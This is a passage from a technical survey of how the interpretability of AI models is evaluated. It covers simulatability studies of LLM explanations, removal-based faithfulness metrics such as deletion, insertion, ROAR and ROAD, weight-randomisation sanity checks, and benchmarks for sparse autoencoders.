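Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted the counterfactual test to language models' written explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Precision is how often such expectations are right, and generality is how wide a range of inputs the explanation covers. In their tests, precision was low and did not correlate with plausibility. Nobody can predict a longer output word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a reader who knows that a news summary will include the key event. That reader can expect a summary about the Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony, but cannot know the phrasing.

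Results from 2026 are more favourable, at least when other language models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most asked for a judgement about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the two descriptions in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models predicted the answer to the second question from the answer to the first, with and without the explanation. To allow for different baselines, Mayne and colleagues define

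normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% would be a normalized gain of 50%, because it removes half of the errors. The explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. But for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

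People seem to gain much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing its explanation of a related answer raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy depended far more on the type of question. Without explanations, it was 82% on questions that changed a word such as "all" to "some", and 36% on questions that challenged an assumption of the original question.

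*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, which here are language models that use explanation tools and report the results in words. The benchmark has 41 scenarios from the survival game Crafter and three game-playing models trained to behave differently. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation and derives five predictions from it, each pairing a change to the game state with the action that should follow. The benchmark then runs the game-playing model on the changed states, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

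The best existing method scored 0.20, while Kim and colleagues' method, which tests the claims in a draft explanation before giving the final version, scored 0.46. A version that only asked the agent to reconsider its draft scored 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests rather than the rewriting. The tests check claims by changing the game state, as the benchmark does, so the improvement is unsurprising. Different explanations are also scored on different predictions, so one that makes a few easy claims can outscore one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score alongside a separate rating of how informative the explanation is. They acknowledge that they did not test whether people can make the same predictions.

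### Language models in place of people

Researchers used programs as predictors even before language models were good enough, to avoid the cost of recruiting people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeats part of Hase and Bansal's comparison, but trains small models to make the predictions instead of using people. After 16 training examples, the models reached 82% accuracy without explanations, 89% with Anchor and 94% with LIME, compared with 71%, 76% and 82% for people. The three conditions rank in the same order for models and people, and the gains from explanations are similar. Sun applies this approach to language models by training a second model of the same architecture to reproduce the first model's outputs from inputs and explanations.

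A language model's predictions don't always match people's. In their experiment with GPT-4's explanations, Hong and Roth also had a language model make the predictions, and it agreed with the human participants only about 60% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. On a larger set of questions, explanations improved a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for the people. The gain measured with one predictor is therefore a poor estimate of the gain for another, particularly for people.

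Language models also use their own knowledge of the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where the classifier was right half of the time. A predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%, but on several datasets the language models scored above 70% when given only the names of the possible labels, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. To do that, they had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both models. Explanations changed their predictions only slightly, and instructing them to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

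### Explanations that leak the answer

Poché and colleagues found that hiding the label names rewards explanations for revealing which label is which. The names are hidden, for example by replacing "surgeon" and "dentist" with "Class_0" and "Class_1", so that a predictor has to rely on the explanation and not just on knowledge of medicine. They added a dummy method that explains an output of "Class_0" with the single word "surgeon". It outscored every real method they compared with it, even though its explanations contain no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden labels. Replacing the words in the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem, because a synonym can also give away the label.

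Leaks can be hard to notice in other tests. In the 2022 simulations, the trained predictors received the explanation of the same input whose output they had to predict, and with LIME they reached 100% after 100 examples. They may have learned to add up LIME's weights, which is the leak that Hase and Bansal designed their forward test to avoid. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's written reasoning includes the statement that the passage does not mention such an office, which nearly reveals that the model will decline to answer.

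### Prediction without understanding

The same experiment shows that an explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything specific to the model. Hong and Roth asked a language model to predict three others' answers to questions about a passage. Reading Llama-3's step-by-step reasoning improved the first model's predictions of Llama-3's answers by 24.0 percentage points, and its predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit thus seems to come from information about the passage and the questions, which would help in predicting any competent reader. The rest may be specific to Llama-3. Mayne and colleagues' results also suggest that explanations contain some model-specific information, since a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting it than those of other models, even stronger ones, that had given the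 same answer.

Another way to separate the two kinds of knowledge is to change the model but keep the task the same. Kim and colleagues used several familiar datasets, including the COMPAS data on reoffending. A language model that wrote explanations without using the classifier scored 0.78 on COMPAS, where chance was 0.5. When the researchers removed the number of prior crimes from the data and retrained the classifier, the language model's explanations still reflected the assumption that prior crimes mattered, and its score fell to 0.54.

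Balancing correct and incorrect outputs serves the same purpose. It makes the score a measure of how well people know the particular model, since knowing the subject is no longer enough to do well. But if a classifier is right 95% of the time, a test in which it is wrong half the time no longer measures how well people would predict it in use.

Inconsistency in a model also limits how well a person can predict it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs. If it answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, even someone who knows this can't expect to predict its answer correctly more than 70% of the time.

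Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoid this problem by predicting changes in how often a model does something. Gemma-3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve its judgements, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them.

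Karvonen and colleagues point out that such predictions have no use in themselves, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. They use prediction to test whether an explanation identifies a cause. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But for one tool, which describes internal activity in words, the output included an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

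## The view that explanations should be scored against the model, without people

Researchers who hold this view test explanations on the model itself, by changing its inputs or weights and recording the effect. They leave people's opinions out of the score because people tend to prefer explanations that look right, whether or not they are faithful to the model. To them, a model is interpretable to the extent that faithful explanations of it are available, so most of the scores are meant to measure faithfulness.

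Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, argue that leaving people out is cheaper and fairer to the classifier. If a classifier recognises cars by the road under them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the road and score badly against a box that people had drawn around the car. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) cite a finding that people's satisfaction with explanations depends largely on their response time and has no clear relation to accuracy. They warn that developers who pursue satisfaction too eagerly may persuade users instead of informing them.

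Computed scores are also easier to repeat. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and cultural background, and researchers who judge by eye can pick favourable examples. Two laboratories that apply the same formula with the same settings to the same model and data should get nearly the same score.

### Removing features

A model with three features is enough to show how most of the scores work:

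*s*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.6 · max(*x*₁, *x*₂) + 0.2 · *x*₃.

Each feature is 0 or 1, and *s* might be the probability that a photograph shows a car. The output to explain is 0.9, for the input (1, 1, 1). Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Features 1 and 2 are substitutes because either one is enough to add 0.6, just as one visible headlight might be as good as two.

Petsiuk and colleagues propose two scores that use only an attribution's ranking of the pixels. For the deletion score, a program removes the pixels a few at a time, most important first, and records the model's probability for the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A smaller area is better, because the probability should fall early if the top-ranked pixels matter. For the insertion score, the program starts from a blurred copy of the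 image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

In the toy model, removing the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Averaging neighbouring outputs gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Each step covers a third of the features, so the area is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.57. For insertion, the program starts from (0, 0, 0).

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
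|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |

The first order does better than the second on both scores. The third has the best insertion score, because feature 2 adds nothing once feature 1 is present, but the worst deletion score, because removing feature 1 has no effect until feature 2 is removed too.

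For rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two scores that need no ranking. If *R* is the set of words or features in the rationale,

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R* kept),

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* removed).

A rationale alone should nearly reproduce the output, so lower sufficiency is better. The output should also drop when the rationale is removed, so higher comprehensiveness is better. In the toy model, keeping only feature 1 gives 0.7, so the rationale {1} has a sufficiency of 0.2. Removing feature 1 leaves the output at 0.9, so its comprehensiveness is 0. The rationale {1, 2} also has a sufficiency of 0.2, but its comprehensiveness is 0.6.

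To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words as rationales and average the results. They also score random attributions, because the scores depend heavily on the model and are hard to judge without a baseline. On film reviews, LIME clearly beat the random attributions on both measures. Its comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random attributions, and its sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.093, compared with 0.330.

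### Predicting the size of a change

An attribution also contains numbers, which a test can treat as predictions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, subtract a perturbation *I* from the input. An attribution *φ* predicts that the output will fall by *I* · *φ*, the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and the observed fall:

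infidelity = average over *I* of (*I* · *φ* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])².

Lower infidelity is better. For the toy model, the Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.2, so the Shapley values have an infidelity of (0.09 + 0.09 + 0) / 3 = 0.06, while the attribution (0, 0, 0.2) has an infidelity of 0. But if the only perturbation removes all three features at once, the output falls by 0.8. The Shapley values sum to 0.8, so their infidelity is 0, while (0, 0, 0.2) has an infidelity of 0.36.

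Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The gradient has the lowest infidelity when the perturbations are tiny changes to single features. When whole features are removed one by one, the best method is to record how much the output falls as each feature is hidden. The Shapley value is best when the sets of features to remove are chosen at random in a particular way. They use this result to design new explanation methods, but it also means that the choice of perturbations largely determines which method scores best.

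A related score, faithfulness correlation, is computed by removing random sets of features of a fixed size and correlating the drop in the output with the sum of the removed features' attributions. In the toy model, the Shapley values get the worst possible score, −1, when each set contains one feature and the best possible score, +1, when each set contains two.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace such reversals to ambiguity in the explanations. A rationale may mean that the output depends on the selected features or that those features are enough to produce it. An attribution may be a set of predictions or only a ranking. Each score is based on one reading, so two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even if neither contains an error. If they are right, a developer has to decide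 what an explanation is supposed to mean before choosing a score for it.

### Stability, concentration and overlap with human markings

Three other kinds of score are common, but an explanation can do well on them without describing the model accurately.

The first kind measures how much an explanation changes when the input barely does. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest distance between the explanation Φ(*x*) and the explanation of any input within a small distance *r* of *x*:

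max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(*y*) − Φ(*x*)‖ over all *y* with ‖*y* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*.

Lower sensitivity is better, but a method that returns the same heatmap for every image gets a perfect 0. Yeh and colleagues therefore don't minimise sensitivity alone. They average attributions over slightly altered copies of the input and find that moderate averaging usually lowers both sensitivity and infidelity.

An unstable explanation can also be correct. If *x*₁ is slightly larger than *x*₂ in the toy model, the gradient is (0.6, 0, 0.2), and if it is slightly smaller, the gradient is (0, 0.6, 0.2). The two gradients are about 0.85 apart, even when the inputs are almost identical, because the model switches from one feature to the other. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, points out that stability scores assume a smooth model.

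Scores for concentration, or sparsity, measure whether an explanation puts most of its weight on a few features. One of them is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. For *n* features with absolute attributions *a*₁, …, *aₙ*, it is

Gini = (sum of |*aᵢ* − *aⱼ*| over all ordered pairs) / (2*n* × sum of the *aᵢ*).

The Gini index of an attribution is 0 if all features have equal weight and approaches 1 if a single feature among many has all the weight. Researchers usually prefer higher values because a short explanation is easier to take in. The formula doesn't involve the model, so an attribution that puts all its weight on one random pixel would get nearly the maximum score. In the toy model, (0, 0, 0.2) scores 0.67 and the Shapley values score 0.08, although the first attribution leaves out the two features that together account for most of the output.

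Overlap scores compare an explanation with a region that people have marked. Relevance mass is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the region. If the region contains K pixels, relevance rank is the fraction of the K top-ranked pixels that lie inside it. For text, DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of words shared by the model's rationale and a person's by the number that appear in either, and count a ratio above 0.5 as a match. Higher is better for all three. As Akhtar notes, a method that always highlighted the foreground would score well whatever the model did, so these scores test plausibility.

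DeYoung and colleagues' results on film reviews show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. Attention weights were better than LIME at ranking the words that people had marked above other words (0.417 against 0.280), but they had lower comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187).

### Tests with a known answer

Overlap can test faithfulness if researchers know which region the model uses. For example, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, every image contains a shape and a digit, and one network learns to name the shape while another learns to name the digit. Both networks receive the same images, so a method that merely traced edges would produce the same heatmap for both. A faithful method should highlight the shape for one network and the digit for the other, and even guided backpropagation did so.

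Such tests can catch an explanation that assigns importance to an irrelevant object, but they don't always determine the right numbers. For example, we know the toy model's exact formula, but it doesn't determine how to divide the 0.6 between features 1 and 2. The features that carry information about the label also aren't necessarily the ones a trained model uses, which matters when researchers retrain the model.

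### Inputs unlike the training data

Setting a feature to 0 is harmless in the toy model because 0 is one of its normal values. But replacing thousands of pixels in a photograph with grey produces an image unlike anything in an image classifier's training data. If the probability of "car" then falls, the pixels may have been important, or the network may respond badly to grey patches.

Petsiuk and colleagues point out that restoring an oval region on a plain background might make a classifier output "balloon", so they start insertion from a blurred image. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

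In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs evidently still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so most of the original drop came from the inputs being unfamiliar to the network.

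Results also depend on the replacement colour. In earlier work described by *Back to the Baseline* (2025), changing it changed the ranking of six attribution methods. The proposed remedy, a score called SRG, compares the curve for removing the most important pixels first with the curve for removing the least important first. Both curves come from images with the same kind of damage, so some of its effect should cancel out.

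Deletion and insertion also favour different heatmaps. In the experiments in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper heatmaps did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion, so a method can improve one of its scores just by changing the size of its patches. The paper prefers deletion because it begins with the real image, while insertion begins far from it.

### Retraining after removal

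Hooker and colleagues' solution is called ROAR, for Remove and Retrain. For each explanation method, they:

1. rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution;
2. replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour;
3. train new networks from scratch on the altered training images;
4. measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy is better, because it means the method found pixels whose information the new networks could not recover elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each altered dataset. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and usually worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help, even though similar averaging by Yeh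 and colleagues usually reduced infidelity. Two variants, one that averages the squares of these attributions and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

These results are weaker evidence about the original network than they seem. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate different networks from the one the attributions explain. Suppose a network recognizes cars only by the left headlight, and the right one is always visible too. Removing the left headlight would ruin the network's outputs, but a new network trained on the altered images could learn to use the right one and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give a poor score to a perfectly faithful explanation.

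"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, on data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. The test deliberately ranks the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone, and the paper presents this as evidence that ROAR correctly exposes a bad ranking.

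But the 12 uninformative features contain noise that also affects the four informative ones, and this noise is much stronger than the signal. The least-squares model they used can subtract the noise by comparing features, and its best solution gives weight to the uninformative features for this purpose, so removing them disrupts the subtraction. The rapid fall without retraining therefore seems to reflect what the original model used, while ROAR measures which features a model needs in order to learn the task. ROAR is the better test for finding where the information in a dataset is, but it can mislead someone debugging a particular network.

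It also requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels of removal with three repetitions, which takes 120 training runs. The researchers could not do this many runs on ImageNet, so they used a small network and the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

### Filling in the gaps

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces a compromise that needs less computation, called ROAD (Remove and Debias). It uses noisy linear imputation, which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The result looks more like a natural image than one with grey patches, so the original network can process it without retraining. The imputation also hides the outline of the removed area, which could otherwise reveal the image's class,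 for instance if the area were shaped like a bird.

When this imputation was used both with and without retraining, the two rankings of eight attribution methods had a correlation of 0.84 if the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 if the least important were. ROAD gives nearly the same ranking as retraining with a small fraction of the computation. However, agreement with retraining is evidence of faithfulness only if retraining is the right standard.

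Blurred heatmaps also tend to score better on both ROAR and ROAD, even though, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out, blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the network. This is probably because removing a compact block of pixels destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels, which can be inferred from their neighbours.

Researchers still use ROAD because the alternatives have problems of their own. *H-Sets* (2026) chooses it over deletion and insertion, which distort the images, and over ROAR, which requires too much computation. It reports the average fall in the model's output over all removal steps. Other recent work keeps the older scores but varies the replacement. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), every score is an average over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. Averaging makes a method less likely to score best only because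 one replacement happens to favour it, but all three replacements still differ from the images the network was trained on.

Some scores for language models keep or remove parts of each word's representation in proportion to its attribution, so a method that gives high attributions to many words keeps or removes more of the text than one that singles out a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts for the expected loss of information before comparing methods. The toy rationales have a similar problem, since {1, 2} has an advantage over {1} in comprehensiveness simply because it is longer.

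### Randomising the weights

Changing the network instead of the input avoids unfamiliar images. In the weight-randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues, described earlier, the score is the similarity between the old and new heatmaps, and lower is better. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation also failed when the researchers randomised one layer at a time.

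A second test randomises the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, though the networks did no better than chance on new images. If a heatmap explains how an image relates to its label, it should differ between a network trained on shuffled labels and one trained on the true labels. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive weight to most of a handwritten digit. They argue that if a heatmap of a CT scan stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

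Whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure. Integrated gradients, whose heatmaps kept their outlines but not their signs, pass only if the measure takes signs into account. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that, after complete randomisation, the heatmap built into its network had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, high enough to suggest failure, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The overlap is more informative here, because smooth maps of positive numbers have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are.

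Newer methods still differ widely on this test. The heatmaps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) look like the output of an edge detector, which made them suspect, but on 100 photographs the regions selected before and after randomisation overlapped by only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one of its own methods, SplitLRP, produced almost identical heatmaps before and after the last three layers were randomised, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00.

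If a method fails the test, that is a good reason not to use it for debugging, at least on that kind of task. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favor, because a method that used the network's weights to generate meaningless noise would pass easily.

### Software and the pursuit of high scores

Software has made these scores routine. Dembinsky and colleagues say that the paper on Quantus, a widely used toolkit, lists 27 metrics in six families: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axioms (mathematical properties an attribution should have). Quantus can randomise a model's weights starting from the output layer, starting from the input layer or in each layer separately. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports results for all three methods, and in each case its heatmaps changed almost completely after the first randomised layer.

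The user still has to choose the settings. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses nine metrics that match Quantus 0.6.0 and states its settings in unusual detail. For faithfulness correlation, it removes 100 random sets, each containing 7,526 of the image's 150,528 colour values (about 5%). For deletion and insertion, it uses 100 steps and replaces pixels with the average colour of the training images. A score reported without such details is hard to interpret, since changing only the size of the sets moved the correlation from −1 to +1 in the toy model.

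Developers can also optimise for a precise formula. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raises comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving any explanation. Its method adds a detector that recognises whether a text is complete, a rationale on its own, or what remains after the rationale is removed. The altered model responds confidently to rationales and unconfidently to remainders, and treats complete texts as before. On a dataset of medical trials, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, compared with 0.16 for LIME on the unaltered model, while performance on the task stayed the same. The method works because texts with missing words are easy to tell from normal ones, the same weakness that Hooker and colleagues found in images.

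Explanations can also be optimised. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches directly for the ranking of pixels with the largest gap between the insertion and deletion areas. This is reasonable if the gap measures faithfulness, but the search could also find rankings that exploit the network's odd responses to altered images. The researchers therefore evaluate the results with two kinds of perturbation and measure how much the scores differ between them. For the best methods, they also find the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

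## The view that interpretability is how much of the network's inner working has been identified

Two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of ten whole numbers from 1 to 10 contains every number exactly once. One network could sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10. Another could look for duplicates, since a list of ten such numbers without duplicates must contain them all. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built hundreds of networks of both kinds, all at least 96% accurate. Changing the list and recording the output would not reveal which method a perfectly accurate network used.

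Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what happens in a network between input and output. On this view, a network is interpretable to the degree that researchers have correctly described its internal parts and steps. Even if people could predict every output, the network would score low if they had no idea how it produced them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that an explanation must cover both what information a network represents and how the network transforms and combines that information from layer to layer.

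Each available score covers part of a network's inner working, such as a single unit, a set of learned features or the mechanism behind one task. Estimating what share of a whole network researchers understand requires combining these scores.

### Describing a single unit

A unit is one of the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output, and its value for a given input is its activation. Network Dissection, a 2017 method for image networks, compares the area of a picture where a unit is most active with the area that people have labelled with a concept, such as "dog". The score is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them. If the unit is active on 30 pixels, the label covers 50 and they overlap on 20, the score is 20/60, or about 0.33. The method totals these pixel counts over a large collection of pictures before dividing, calls a unit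 a detector if its score passes a threshold, and rates a network by its detectors. It can only find concepts that people have labelled.

Automated scoring needs no labels, because a language model writes the description. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activate a unit and ask what they have in common. A separate copy of the model then receives the description and 100 texts, of which 50 activate the unit and 50 random ones do not. It predicts which are which. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it, the score is

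(number of texts classified correctly) / (number of texts),

so guessing gives about 0.5.

Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive texts can give a high score to a description that is too broad, because few of the inactive texts fit the description. Suppose a unit is active exactly when a text contains the word "Tuesday", but the description is "days of the week". Each day appears in 1% of ordinary texts, and no text mentions two. The second model predicts correctly for all 50 active texts. About 3 of the 50 randomly chosen inactive texts mention another day, and the model predicts incorrectly for those, so the score is (50 + 47)/100 = 0.97. In 10,000 ordinary texts, however, the description predicts activity in 700, and the unit is active in only 100 of them, so six out of seven predictions of activity are wrong.

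Other versions require more detail. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses fuzzing, in which a language model sees texts with some words marked and judges whether the marks show where the unit is active. An older method, simulation, takes a lot of compute because the language model has to predict the unit's activations, which are then correlated with the real ones.

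### Features learned by a second network

Many units respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. These features are internal to the network, unlike the input features that attribution methods score.

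A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates a list of activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*,

where the *dⱼ* are learned directions and the *zⱼ*, called latents, say how much of each direction is present. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the size of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google with 2,304 activations per layer, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

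A good approximation does not make the latents meaningful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could use a separate one for every list of activations, which would give a perfect reconstruction and no insight. SAEBench therefore tests autoencoders in eight ways:

| Metric | Question |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well does the language model predict text if the reconstruction replaces the real activations? |
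| Automated interpretability | Can a language model predict from a description when a latent is active? |
| Sparse probing | Are one or a few latents enough to recognise a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment? |
| Feature absorption | Does a latent for "starts with S" skip some words that start with S? |
| RAVEL | Can changing latents move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French? |
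| Unlearning | Can suppressing latents remove knowledge of biology and leave other knowledge intact? |
| Spurious correlation removal | Does removing the latents for gender stop a biased classifier of professions from relying on gender? |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does removing the latents for one class harm the recognition of that class only? |

Karvonen and colleagues ran these tests on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The Matryoshka design, which learns coarse and fine features together, was slightly worse than some others at reconstruction but clearly better at keeping concepts apart. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but it made absorption worse in most designs. The researchers advise against combining the metrics into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. There is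 therefore no agreed measure of how much an autoencoder has identified, even for a single layer.

### Random controls

Descriptions of internal features can score well even when the network has learned nothing, just as some heatmaps stay the same after a network loses its trained weights. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights, then scored descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. In a control where every occurrence of a word entered the network as new random noise, the scores were near chance.

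The control suggests that the high scores come from latents for single words. A random network receives the same vector each time it reads "Tuesday", so a latent for that word can appear without training and is as easy to describe as one in a trained network. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the random networks, latents mostly responded to one word or a few, which supports this explanation. In the trained networks, latents became less tied to single words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that the average score cannot show whether autoencoders capture what trained networks learn. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider in the smaller models.

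Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, the directions *dⱼ* stayed at their random starting values. In a softer version, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The results they highlight are close to those of ordinary autoencoders:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Restricted autoencoder |
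|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The softer version still leaves a lot of room for learning, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a completely unrelated direction, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learned directions do help on these two tests. They barely help on sparse probing, where fixed random directions and learned ones both scored 0.70 at one setting. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

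Artificial data with known features allow a more direct check. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. If real networks are similar, an autoencoder could reconstruct a layer's activations well and still miss most of what the layer represents.

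*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same approach to test SAEBench's metrics. Spurious correlation removal ranked an autoencoder that was perfect by construction below 11 of 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, scores on this metric and on targeted probe perturbation fell during training when 500 latents were removed, as if training made the autoencoder worse. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics. Sparse probing scores followed true quality fairly well, but on the simplest tasks nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, so the scores did not separate good autoencoders from mediocre ones.

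Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 measurements distinguished the variants reliably, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the others was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. This suggests that larger tests could fix part of the problem.

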